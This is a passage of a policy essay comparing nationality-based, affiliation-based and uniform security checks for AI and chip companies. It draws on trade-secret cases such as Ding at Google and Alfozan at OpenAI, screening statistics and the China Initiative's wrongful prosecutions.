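In August 2020 Ding began talking to a recruiter in China, who later introduced him to six companies there without much success. In May 2022 he had a more promising call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and began copying confidential documents to his personal cloud account. He agreed to become Rongshu's chief technology officer while still working for Google, then left to found his own company, Zhisuan. By April 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,200 documents. They described Google's custom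 AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

Ding seems mainly to have wanted to become a successful founder, and he told investors that he could copy and improve on Google's system. In late 2023 he also looked for state support. He said a state-owned company in Shanghai was willing to help invest 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in Zhisuan, and he applied to a Shanghai talent programme, promising to help bring China's computing power up to an international level.

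Google noticed in early December 2023 that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator called him while he was in China. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Three weeks later, someone told Google about a pitch Ding had given in Beijing. The company went back through his activity logs, found hundreds more files and called the FBI.

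In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had based the theft counts on uploads that ended in April 2023, but their evidence of his plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October of that year. At an earlier hearing, Chhabria told prosecutors that they "never linked" the two, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

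Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case has strongly influenced the debate about vetting. In the April letter published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, Grassley and Banks used Ding's conviction as their example of Chinese espionage against American companies. The theft could have helped China, but prosecutors have not proved that Ding stole for the Chinese state. The State Department did not need that proof to sanction Zhisuan in October, along with four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the Chinese investment firm that backed Zhisuan. The law it used covers significant theft of American trade secrets, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese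 Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The FBI arrested Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, on October 9, 2026, and no court has yet tried his case. He studied at MIT, worked at Meta and joined OpenAI in July 2025. Dwoskin and colleagues report that he was also a part-time partner at a venture capital fund that promotes the technology industry in the Middle East. Saxena reported in July 2024 that OpenAI and Google had tightened their vetting for fear of Chinese spying. A screen designed to detect Chinese spying would probably not have flagged Alfozan.

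*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint against Alfozan. On September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room, and the company worked out that someone had put it there about two days earlier. Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room. Prosecutors say CCTV showed him near the room on several dates, and that on October 5 he went in and appeared to look behind the television. The recorder's contents were encrypted, so it is unclear what, if anything, he obtained.

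The Saudi engineer in the OpenAI case is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The complaint does not allege spying. In a filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with Alfozan throughout 2025 and 2026 and was recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), the royal told him in May 2026 that the country needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100". It is unclear whether the recruiting began before OpenAI hired him. The Saudi consulate offered to help with bail after his arrest, but this is weak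 evidence of spying because governments often help citizens who get into trouble abroad. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors also allege a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and infant son to fly home in business class, which would be more unusual than help with bail.

In November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Prosecutors answered that nobody should assume their investigation was complete. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they were due to ask a judge on December 3 to return him to custody.

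### Nvidia and Palantir

Jensen Huang, the co-founder of Nvidia, is an American citizen who was born in Taiwan. In November 2026 he admitted an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that has bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. US officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security recruited her. Ma cites reports that American surveillance revealed her passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage. Nvidia's board began an investigation but does not think that company or national security secrets got out. Jensen Huang is no longer chief executive.

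Officials' claims about Alice Huang, who was outside Nvidia but close to its most powerful employee, are suspicions. US intelligence agencies had raised alarms about the relationship, but Jensen Huang kept his access to President Trump and senior officials. O'Neill, the former FBI operative, told Fortune that such an approach may begin at a conference or on a dating app, and that warning signs include persistent questions about sensitive business and a relationship that moves unusually fast.

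Lawmakers responded by pushing three bills on chip exports, chip tracking and chip-making equipment, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). None of the bills is about vetting staff.

Constantin reports that prosecutors have also charged a Russian with stalking employees of the data-analysis company Palantir. If the aim was to frighten or recruit them, screening employees for foreign ties would do little to help. Palantir would instead need to protect its employees and make it easy for them to report an approach.

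### Apple, chip makers and American rivals

Xiaolang Zhang, whom news reports described as a Chinese national, worked on Apple's self-driving car project. In 2018 he went to China on paternity leave, then told Apple he was resigning and planned to work for XPeng, a Chinese carmaker. Apple checked his network activity and found a surge of downloads. The FBI arrested him at the airport before he could fly to China. He pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets, and a judge later sentenced him to 120 days in prison.

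In 2023 ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, disclosed that a former employee in China had taken technical data. ASML did not name him, but Saxena reports that he stole the data for Huawei. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer, who had worked for ASML and another Dutch chip company, to three years in prison for passing chip-making information to Russia.

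In South Korea, the best-known thieves are mostly Koreans. In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking memory-chip technology to ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese chip maker with state investors, which had hired him. The thief at Samsung's rival SK Hynix was a Chinese national who had joined the company in 2013. She printed thousands of pages of technical material shortly before leaving for Huawei in 2022, and a trial court sentenced her to 18 months in prison in 2024. Like Zhang, both seem to have been changing jobs.

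Engineers also take secrets to American companies. Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer, downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving in 2016 to start a company that Uber soon bought. The Google project, by then called Waymo, became more suspicious when a supplier accidentally included it on an email with a circuit-board design that resembled its own. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets in 2020 and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying secrets about its Grok AI models when he was about to join OpenAI.

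### What each rule would have stopped

The table below shows when, if ever, each rule would have stopped the person in each case. For this comparison, the nationality rule covers only Chinese nationals in sensitive jobs, affiliation checks take place at hiring and every year afterwards, and uniform checks include download alerts, reports of foreign contacts and exit reviews. Where no court has convicted the person, the entry shows what would have happened if the allegations are true.

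| Case | Status | Nationality rule | Affiliation rule | Uniform checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Convicted of theft, appealing; espionage counts overturned | Yes, at hiring in 2019 | No, state ties came after the uploads | Probably, at the first uploads in May 2022 |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged, awaiting trial | No, he is Saudi | Possibly, if he had disclosed the royal's approaches | Partly, staff found the recorder after about two days |
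| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Officials suspect Alice Huang | No, he is American | No, he has no known state tie | Possibly, if he had to report the relationship |
| Palantir stalking | Charged | No, the accused is Russian | Unlikely | Unlikely, though staff could report an approach |
| Zhang, Apple | Convicted | Yes, at hiring | No, he was joining a private company | Probably, when he downloaded the files |
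| Former employee in China, ASML | Theft disclosed by the company | Yes, if he was Chinese | Unclear | Possibly, when he took the data |
| Russian engineer, ASML | Convicted | No | Unclear, depends when his contacts began | Possibly, when he copied the files |
| Former manager, Samsung | Convicted at trial | No, he is Korean | No, the Chinese job came later | Possibly, before he left |
| Engineer, SK Hynix | Convicted at trial | Yes, at hiring | No, the Huawei job came later | Probably, when she printed the pages |
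| Levandowski, Google | Convicted, then pardoned | No | No | Probably, when he downloaded the files |

A nationality rule would have stopped three of these people, and perhaps a fourth. Its main advantage is that it would have done so before they saw anything worth taking. But the rule would have had to cover a great many jobs. None of the convictions in the table involved model weights. Ding took documents about chips and data-centre software, and he could still have stolen them if Google had barred Chinese nationals only from jobs with access to weights. At ASML's Chinese offices, a nationality rule would presumably have excluded most of the staff.

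A citizens-only rule would have stopped the Russian engineer as well as Alfozan, but it would still have missed Levandowski and Jensen Huang.

The affiliation rule does worst, mainly because Ding had no known state tie to disclose when Google hired him and had already uploaded the documents by the time he was courting state bodies. The first company he joined on the side was also a private start-up. Annual questions would have given him several chances to admit his outside work, but he lied when an investigator asked him directly. If Google had asked about outside jobs of every kind, it could at least have dismissed him for a false answer once it found out.

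The rule would have been more likely to work in Alfozan's case. If asked about approaches from foreign officials, an honest employee might have mentioned the Saudi royal, and a company could have talked to him about it without assuming disloyalty. But a job offer is not yet an affiliation, and a rule that counted every unsolicited offer from abroad would flag many sought-after AI researchers.

The table is also somewhat unfair to affiliation screening, because it leaves out anyone whom an existing check for state ties turned away.

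Uniform checks look most favourable, but several of the judgments behind that depend on hindsight. Google already kept logs and employed investigators, yet it did not stop Ding from copying documents for 11 months. When it did notice something, about 19 months after the first uploads, the investigator looked into 66 files and accepted Ding's word about the rest. Google could have reviewed everything he had uploaded since joining, regardless of his nationality. OpenAI did better in Alfozan's case by finding the recorder quickly, but its access limits allegedly failed to keep him out of a room he had no permission to enter.

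Uniform checks would also have taken effect later than a nationality rule, usually when the thief was copying material, and an alert is of limited use if the thief is already on a plane.

### How much the cases can support

Ten cases are too few to estimate how often each rule works, and they aren't a random sample. They all became public, most of them because the thief left an obvious trail. Another ten could easily give a different result. For example, *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes an indictment of three San Jose engineers accused of stealing from Google and other companies and sending confidential data to places including Iran. If the charges are true, adding those three would make a rule about Chinese nationals look less useful, whereas adding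 three more cases like Ding's would make it look better.

The cases can show that a particular failure happens. Levandowski's case shows that foreigners are not the only people who steal valuable technology, and Ding's suggests that a clean record at hiring is not enough to rule out later theft.

The cases also suggest that the tie that matters often forms after hiring. In five of the convictions (Ding, Zhang, the Samsung manager, the SK Hynix engineer and Levandowski), the thief had worked for the employer for years and then took a new job or started a company, or was about to. None had a publicly known tie at hiring that would have predicted this. But five cases are weak evidence. If 45% of all such thieves had a visible tie when hired, the chance that five randomly chosen ones would all lack one is 0.55^5, or about 5%. So even five random cases could not rule out a share of 40%, and these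 were not chosen at random.

No court has found that anyone in the table was a trained spy placed in the company by a foreign intelligence service, though companies may fail to catch such people.

Another problem is that companies never report some thefts. Ding's theft nearly went unreported because Google's investigator had closed the case before the tip arrived. Without the tip, Google would have recorded only a minor policy breach by an employee who then resigned.

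A company has several reasons to keep a theft quiet. A trial can expose more of its secrets, investors may be alarmed, and a company that sells to China may want to avoid a public dispute there. In April, Grassley and Banks asked the nine AI companies whether they have a policy of telling the government when they suspect that someone linked to a foreign country has taken weights or other sensitive information, and, if not, why.

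The effect of these hidden cases on the comparison depends on which ones companies hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees commit ten thefts for American rivals and ten for Chinese companies. If employers report one of the thefts for American rivals to the police and five of those for Chinese companies, the public record will contain five times as many Chinese cases as American ones, though both are equally common. A nationality rule would then look much more effective than it is. If companies instead hide thefts in their Chinese offices to protect their business there, the record will understate the Chinese share and make the rule look worse.

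Reports of failed attempts would be just as useful as reports of thefts. If an alert stops an engineer from copying a folder and the company quietly dismisses them, outsiders never learn that the control worked. Companies could share such cases with each other, without names, and include what they knew about the person at hiring. That would give them a better basis for choosing among the three rules than the few thefts that reach court.

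## How many thieves each rule catches and how many innocent people it stops

Court cases show who stole technology, but not how many innocent people a rule would have turned away while stopping them. Estimating that takes the base rate of insiders, written here as b, and two other numbers: the detection rate d, the share of insiders whom the screen flags, and the false-alarm rate f, the share of innocent people whom it flags. The share of flagged people who really are insiders is then

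(b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

The top line is the insiders the screen flags, and the bottom line adds the innocent people it flags.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example in which 10,000 staff at national security agencies, ten of them spies, take a lie-detector test that is more accurate than real ones are likely to be. Between 95% and 99.5% of those who fail are innocent, depending on how strict the test is. If 10,000 criminal suspects take the same test and half are guilty, only 2% to 17% of those who fail are innocent. The council found that the proportion of guilty people among those tested affects the result far more than the test's accuracy does, and that the same holds for any other screening method of similar accuracy.

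### What the recorded rate implies

The closest published figure to a base rate for an AI company is Nowrasteh's rate for people born in China, 1 in 404,000 a year, which counts only identified spies. At that rate, a company with 1,000 China-born staff would have about one identified spy every 400 years.

That rate is surely too low for an AI company, because many thieves are never caught and most people in the population used to calculate it have no secrets to steal. At a hundred times the rate, the company would have a spy about every four years. If people stay five years on average, roughly one China-born employee in 800 would turn out to be a spy. The multiplier of 100 is a guess, and a supporter of a nationality rule could defend a larger one.

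### A company with five insiders

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 600 of them Chinese nationals. Five employees are thieves, three of them Chinese nationals. Four of the five have a tie to a foreign state, and the company finds half of such ties. The affiliation rule flags 60 people in all. Both rules exclude everyone they flag.

| | Nationality rule | Affiliation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders caught | 3 | 2 |
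| Insiders missed | 2 | 3 |
| Innocent people stopped | 597 | 58 |
| Share of flagged people who are insiders | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| Innocent people stopped per insider caught | 199 | 29 |

The nationality rule catches one more insider than the affiliation rule and stops 539 more innocent people. Most of the people the affiliation rule stops are innocent too, but an interview might clear many of them, for example by showing that a contract ended years ago. An interview cannot clear someone stopped for being a Chinese national, because they would still be one afterward.

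To catch three insiders under the affiliation rule, investigators would have to find three of the four ties, or 75%. They would then also find more ties among innocent people. If that number rose in proportion, the rule would stop 87 innocent people, still far fewer than 597.

If fewer than three of the five insiders had a foreign-government tie, the affiliation rule could not match the nationality rule even if investigators found every tie. This is a real possibility, because none of the thieves in the five convictions discussed earlier had a publicly known tie at hiring that would have predicted the theft.

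The nationality rule's results depend just as much on an assumption about how much more likely Chinese nationals are than other employees to be insiders. They are 11 times as likely if there are three insiders among the 600 Chinese nationals and two among the 4,400 other employees. The next table shows the results for different ratios, with the total kept at five insiders. The figures are averages, so they include fractions of a person. The last column is based on the earlier assumption that four of the five insiders have a tie.

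| Risk of a Chinese national compared with a colleague | Insiders the nationality rule catches | Innocent people stopped per insider caught | Share of ties the affiliation rule must find to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 4.1 | 146 | Cannot match |
| 11 times | 3.0 | 199 | 75% |
| 4 times | 1.8 | 339 | 44% |
| Equal | 0.6 | 999 | 15% |

The ratio of 32 is Nowrasteh's figure for all cases, though he measured birthplace rather than nationality. The ratio of about four is the gap in commercial spying that remained after the earlier illustrative allowance for access to secrets and closer scrutiny. Both are defensible starting points, but they lead to quite different views of the nationality rule.

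### Weighing a stolen model against a lost hire

Counting people gives a missed insider and a rejected innocent person equal weight, but security officers would consider the missed insider worse. Using the earlier figures, a stolen model costs the company $10 billion and losing a good candidate costs it $1 million, so one theft is as bad as 10,000 lost hires.

In the invented company, the nationality rule is better than the affiliation rule if one theft is worse than 539 lost hires. If a theft is as bad as 10,000 lost hires, the nationality rule is better by a wide margin. It is still better if the company's other controls would stop nine in ten attempted thefts, which cuts the expected loss from a missed insider to 1,000 lost hires. If they would stop 99 in 100, the expected loss falls to 100 lost hires and the affiliation rule is better.

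But five insiders in 5,000 is a lot. If the three Chinese nationals among them became insiders over five years, they did so at about 400 times Nowrasteh's rate. With fewer insiders, the nationality rule catches fewer people but stops just as many innocent ones. If each theft costs $10 billion and there are no other controls, the two rules break even at about 22 times his rate. If other controls stop nine attempts in ten, the break-even point rises to about 220 times his rate.

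Given these numbers, someone who thinks undetected theft is very common and AI companies have weak controls can reasonably prefer the nationality rule. But the $1 million covers only the company's loss. If the harm to the rejected person is also valued at $1 million, the break-even points double.

The $10 billion also applies only to people who can take a whole model. If 100 of the 5,000 employees can reach the weights and 12 of those are Chinese nationals, a rule for those jobs alone would stop about 12 people. Each of them would be no more likely to be an insider than before, but the company would get most of the protection counted in the calculation while losing a fiftieth as many staff.

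### How many ties a company can find

The assumption that investigators find half of all ties probably makes the affiliation rule look more accurate than it is. Innocent people have little reason to hide a past job or scholarship, so most of their ties appear on the disclosure form, but insiders are more likely to leave theirs off. If investigators found only a quarter of the insiders' ties, the rule would catch one insider instead of two and still stop 58 innocent people.

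A secret contract is particularly hard to find because the form depends on the employee's honesty and the contract may not appear in any public database. The Cato Institute cites James Patrick Lewis, an American-born professor at West Virginia University, who was convicted of fraud for lying about his involvement with a Chinese programme. An affiliation rule covers people like him, but finding the tie requires payment or travel records, or a tip.

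Some applicants hide their whole identity, and Anthropic told investors that it expects such people to keep targeting it, according to Constantin. If an applicant uses a stolen identity, the background check examines another person's history.

One such applicant got a job at Exabeam, a security software company. Steve Povolny, its vice-president for AI strategy and security research, describes the case in TechRadar's *A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline*. The man applied as "Trevor Rothluebber" with a stolen identity and a forged driving licence, probably made with AI. He did very well in a technical interview and a take-home test, passed a video interview and cleared the background check. An outside identity-verification firm missed forged documents, and nobody noticed that his references were fake. The hiring team did suspect he was using AI to answer questions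 during the video call.

Exabeam caught him when he first logged in, because his username matched one that a threat-intelligence service had linked to North Korean operatives. Its software also flagged behaviour that was unusual for a new employee, and the security team isolated his laptop before he could do much damage. Exabeam has a commercial interest in telling this story, and a more careful operative would have chosen a new username. But the case shows that passing a background check can mean little. Povolny recommends in-person interviews for jobs with meaningful access and closer monitoring of every new employee for the first few weeks, neither of which depends on nationality.

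Vetting at hiring also cannot find ties that form later. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in 2026 that Chinese military intelligence officers were posing as recruiters on sites such as LinkedIn and Upwork. According to TechRadar, they advertise seemingly legitimate work to people who already have access to sensitive information. Asking employees about their ties every year might reveal such work, if they realise that it ties them to a government and choose to mention it.

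The National Research Council warned that agencies that rely too much on an imperfect screen may relax their other security. The warning applies to both rules. A company may watch its staff less closely once it has excluded every Chinese national, or once it has checked everyone's contracts and found nothing.

### University lists that flag too many people

A company can try to find more ties by counting weaker ones, such as a degree from a university with military links. The American government's screening of student visas under Proclamation 10043 shows how quickly such a rule can expand to cover more people.

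In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to estimate how many people the proclamation affects. They had no official list, so they assumed that it mainly covers 11 civilian universities on the Entity List, including the Seven Sons of National Defence. Using the universities' own employment reports, they estimated that about 2,850 of the 2019 graduates went straight on to study in the United States.

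Zwetsloot and colleagues then allowed for people who had worked first or had other ties, and estimated that 3,000 to 5,000 people would be blocked a year. They had little confidence in this estimate, which includes students who never apply because they expect a refusal. Officials had compared similar figures with the 370,000 Chinese students in the country, which makes the share about 1%. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought it fairer to compare the number blocked with the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start graduate courses in science, technology, engineering or mathematics each year, which makes the share 16% to 27%.

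Recorded refusals were lower. The State Department refused 1,964 visas under the proclamation in fiscal 2021, according to the immigration-law site Law and Border, but the number for the following year is unclear from the department's figures. Both counts can be right, because refusals don't include people the policy deterred from applying.

Neither number measures how many of these students would have passed technology to the Chinese military. CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* gives some evidence on where graduates go. It found that China's state-owned defence companies hired about 6,000 graduates of 29 leading universities in 2019, and that three-quarters of them, or 4,500, came from the Seven Sons. The employment reports that Zwetsloot and colleagues used list about 47,500 graduates of those seven universities that year, so only about one in ten went directly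 to a state defence company. Others may have joined the armed forces or moved to a defence company later, but a screener who treats every Seven Sons graduate as a defence worker will usually be wrong.

The list also misses the quarter of the defence companies' recruits who came from other universities. CSET found that the vast majority of China's civilian universities have at least some connection to the defence industry. Adding all of them to the list would make the affiliation rule close to a nationality rule for people educated in China.

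Membership of the Seven Sons partly reflects how China organises its universities. Murphy (2024), in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, explains that after 1949 China copied the Soviet system, in which many ministries ran their own universities. Most of these universities moved to other authorities after a 1999 reform, but the Seven Sons still answer to the industry ministry, which funds them and helps choose their leaders. Shanghai Jiao Tong University belonged to the group in 1961 but no longer does. Murphy thinks working with these universities carries more risk, but that American institutions should look at the particular project, person and field before deciding.

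In practice, American visa officers seem to have paid little attention to what applicants studied. The Niskanen Center's *How Will Revoking Chinese Student Visas Actually Work* reports that officers refused students because of their university, whether or not they studied a sensitive subject. It also estimates that a policy based on all the subjects relevant to 18 critical technologies could reach more than 100,000 students from China and Hong Kong, over a third of the total.

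Using a university list could roughly double the number of innocent people an AI company stops. Of the Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in 2017 after a first degree in China, 10% had earned that first degree at one of the 11 universities. If the same share applied to the invented company's 600 Chinese nationals, counting the degree as a tie would flag up to 60 more people. Unless it also caught another insider, the rule would stop 59 innocent people for each insider caught, up from 29.

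### Nationality as a reason to look more closely

A company could also use nationality to decide whom to investigate more thoroughly, and exclude only those about whom it finds something worrying. Suppose it catches half of the insiders it investigates and wrongly flags one innocent person in 50. Investigating the 600 Chinese nationals would catch 1.5 insiders on average and exclude about 12 innocent people. Investigating 600 employees chosen at random would exclude about the same number of innocent people but catch only 0.3 insiders.

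Investigating all 5,000 employees would catch 2.5 insiders and exclude about 100 innocent people. It would also take more than eight times as much work as investigating only the Chinese nationals. If each investigation took two days, the total would be 10,000 working days instead of 1,200.

Using nationality this way does much less harm than a bar, because nearly all the innocent people keep their jobs. But they bear a burden that their colleagues avoid, and the company catches only half as many insiders as it would under the nationality rule. The result also depends on what counts as worrying. If an investigator treats parents in China as enough to refuse access, as Harvey did in the clearance case, the closer check will exclude most Chinese nationals, much as a bar would.

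The check might deter some insiders it would not catch. The National Research Council thought a screen could be useful in this way even if almost no one failed it, as long as people were unsure how strict it was. Deterrence might work on an engineer tempted by a job offer in Shanghai, but it would probably work less well on someone whose parents have been threatened by an intelligence officer.

### How much more often to check a higher-risk group

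William Press, a computational scientist at Los Alamos and the University of Texas, showed in 2009 that it can be a mistake to check people in proportion to their risk, so that a group with 32 times the risk gets 32 times the checks. His proof, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, assumes a population with one culprit. Each check picks a person at random, and nobody records who has already been checked, as at an airport.

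Let r be the chance that a given person is the culprit, and s the chance that any one check picks that person. If that person is the culprit, it takes 1/s checks on average to reach them. The expected number of checks is therefore the sum of r/s over everyone in the population.

If N people are checked equally, s is 1/N for each person and the sum is N. If checks are proportional to risk, s equals r, so each term is 1 and the sum is again N. Proportional checking is no faster than ignoring risk because it repeatedly checks the same high-risk innocent people. The sum is smallest when s is proportional to the square root of r, so a person with 32 times the risk should get about 5.7 times as many checks.

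Suppose the invented company now has only one insider, and each Chinese national is 32 times as likely to be that person as a colleague of another nationality. There is then an 81% chance that the insider is a Chinese national. The table compares four ways of checking people, assuming that the insider is always identified if checked. For the last column, the company has time to check about 600 different people in a single round.

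| How the company chooses people | Average number of checks to reach the insider | Chance of reaching the insider in one round |
|---|---|---|
| At random, everyone equally | 5,000 | 12% |
| At random, in proportion to risk | 5,000 | 67% |
| At random, by the square root of risk | About 2,570 | 37% |
| From a list, highest risk first | About 770 | 81% |

Press's square-root rule halves the number of checks compared with equal or proportional selection, but working through a list is much faster. In *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) explain that an investigator who can list people and control the order should start with those at highest risk. The square-root rule is for random checks that may select the same person more than once. An employer has a staff list and can record who has passed, so the square-root rule is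 the wrong one for a one-off background check.

A check may also fail to recognise the insider. Suppose each check has a 50% chance of catching an insider. Each time a person passes, the chance that they are an insider roughly halves. Under Hoogstrate and Klaassen's formula for this case, the company should check each Chinese national five times before checking anyone else once, because it takes five halvings to bring a 32-fold risk down to a colleague's. That would be a poor policy in practice, because the formula assumes that each check is independent, whereas an investigator who misses a forged degree once will probably miss it again.

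The statistician Xiao-Li Meng argued in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (2012) that Press had chosen the wrong goal. A terrorist needs to get through only once, so Meng thought security staff should minimise the chance of an escape, not the average time to a capture. If there is only one round of checks, that means checking the people at highest risk, but as the number of rounds grows, the best pattern approaches equal checks for everyone. High-risk people will almost certainly be checked at some point anyway, so extra checks do more good on people who might otherwise never be checked.

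Meng also corrected a formula in Press's 2010 follow-up article that could give some people a more than 100% chance of being checked. The corrected formula gives those people a 100% chance and divides the remaining checks among everyone else in proportion to the square root of their risk.

Giving someone the ability to copy model weights is more like Meng's single-round case, since one theft may be enough. This supports screening the highest-risk people most closely before they get access. Random audits of download logs over several years are closer to the many-round case, which supports treating everyone much the same.

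All these results assume that each person's risk is known. If Chinese nationals pose four times the risk their colleagues do, the square-root rule calls for checking them twice as often, and if the risks are equal, it calls for no extra checks. Meng points out that over many rounds, checking everyone equally does nearly as well as the best pattern and requires no risk figures. He also warns that terrorists may exploit any unequal pattern. Similarly, a Chinese intelligence officer who knew that a company mainly audited its Chinese staff could try to recruit one of their American colleagues.

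## Wrongful accusations under the China Initiative

The innocent people in the invented company lose a job or sit through an interview. In the US government's real search for ties to China, some of the people it wrongly suspected were arrested or spent years under investigation. The Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against technology theft for China's benefit, from November 2018 to February 2022.

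A Department of Justice fact sheet listed ten goals for the China Initiative. One was to give trade-secret investigations enough resources, and another was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry whom China was drawing into transferring technology. None of the goals mentioned a suspect's citizenship or ancestry. On paper, the Initiative targeted people who worked for the Chinese state, which makes it closer to an affiliation rule than a nationality rule.

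### From stolen secrets to missing paperwork

Professors publish most of what they discover, so universities were an unlikely place to look for stolen secrets. Kim (2021) found in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* that only 3% of cases under the act from 1996 to 2020 alleged theft from academic or government research institutions. At universities, investigators mostly found disclosure failures, such as omitting a Chinese post from a grant application or a foreign bank account from a tax filing. These omissions can be federal crimes if deliberate.

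The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case or a complete list. MIT Technology Review made the most thorough count, identifying 77 cases and more than 150 defendants by December 2021. None of the cases from 2018 concerned research disclosures, but 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020 did. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. According to The Wire China, the same investigation found that about 20 academics based in the United States had been indicted, and that prosecutors had formally accused only one of them of stealing secrets.

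By then, about 40 defendants had pleaded guilty to or been convicted of at least one offense, roughly seven in ten of the 55 or so whose cases had ended. Critics often say that the Initiative convicted only a quarter of the people it charged. That is true but misleading, because it counts some 95 defendants who still faced charges, most of them hackers, officials and others whom American police could not reach. Seven in ten is still a poor record for federal prosecutors. The Pew Research Center found that courts or prosecutors dismissed the charges against only 8% of federal defendants in 2018.

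In July 2021, prosecutors dropped cases against five Chinese scientists whom they had accused of hiding military ties on their visa applications. FBI analysts had questioned whether the form's wording on military service was clear to people who worked at China's military medical universities.

Carol Lam, a federal prosecutor for 20 years, blames the pressure to produce cases. Prosecutors normally have more potential cases than they can handle and choose the strongest. In a commentary published with Kim's study, Lam argues that an "initiative" reverses this because officials decide in advance that there will be more cases of a certain kind. John Demers, who led the China Initiative, told the US attorneys that one case each per year would be great and two would be very impressive. Lam saw the same thing after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when task forces meant to prosecute large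 bank frauds raised their case counts by prosecuting small thefts by tellers.

### Three professors

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came from China and became an American citizen. The FBI arrested him in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of fraud for omitting his positions in China from an Energy Department grant application, and of failing to report a Chinese bank account. They also drew attention to about $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT's president replied that this money was for a collaboration with the whole institute, and MIT paid for Chen's defence.

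Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in Boston, said the problem was that Chen had lied about his collaboration, not the collaboration itself. Lam doubts this, because on the same occasion the head of the FBI's Boston office warned about Chinese students who steal intellectual property and professors who take it to China, though nobody had charged Chen with either.

The case against Gang Chen lasted a year, according to the government statements cited in Skadden's *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement* (2022). Energy Department officials told prosecutors that the application had not required Chen to list the positions and that the department would have given him the grant anyway. Lelling's successor, Rachael Rollins, then dropped all the charges. Chen said he was trying to return to normal but would "never be the same Gang Chen again", according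 to Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump’s Troubled ‘China Initiative’ After Failures, Criticism* (2022).

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, was born in China and is a Canadian citizen. The FBI suspected him of spying and followed him and his son for nearly two years, but found no evidence of it. Prosecutors instead charged him with defrauding NASA by concealing a part-time job at Beijing University of Technology. The job mattered because the Wolf Amendment restricts NASA's spending on work with China.

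Hu was the first academic to go on trial under the Initiative, in June 2021. The lead FBI agent admitted in court that he had used false information to link Hu to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree on a verdict. The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* describes wide criticism of the case, including criticism of the government's warrantless seizure of documents. The government wanted a second trial, but in September the judge, Thomas Varlan, acquitted Hu of every charge, ruling that no reasonable jury could have convicted him. Kim notes that the university had known about the Beijing job. It later gave Hu his position back.

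Charles Lieber, the former head of Harvard's chemistry department, was born in the United States and has no Chinese ancestry. He signed a contract with Wuhan University of Technology under the Thousand Talents programme, China's best-known scheme for recruiting scientists abroad. The contract offered him up to $50,000 a month, about $150,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan. When Defense Department investigators asked him about the programme in 2018, he denied taking part. He also misled Harvard, which passed his false account to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

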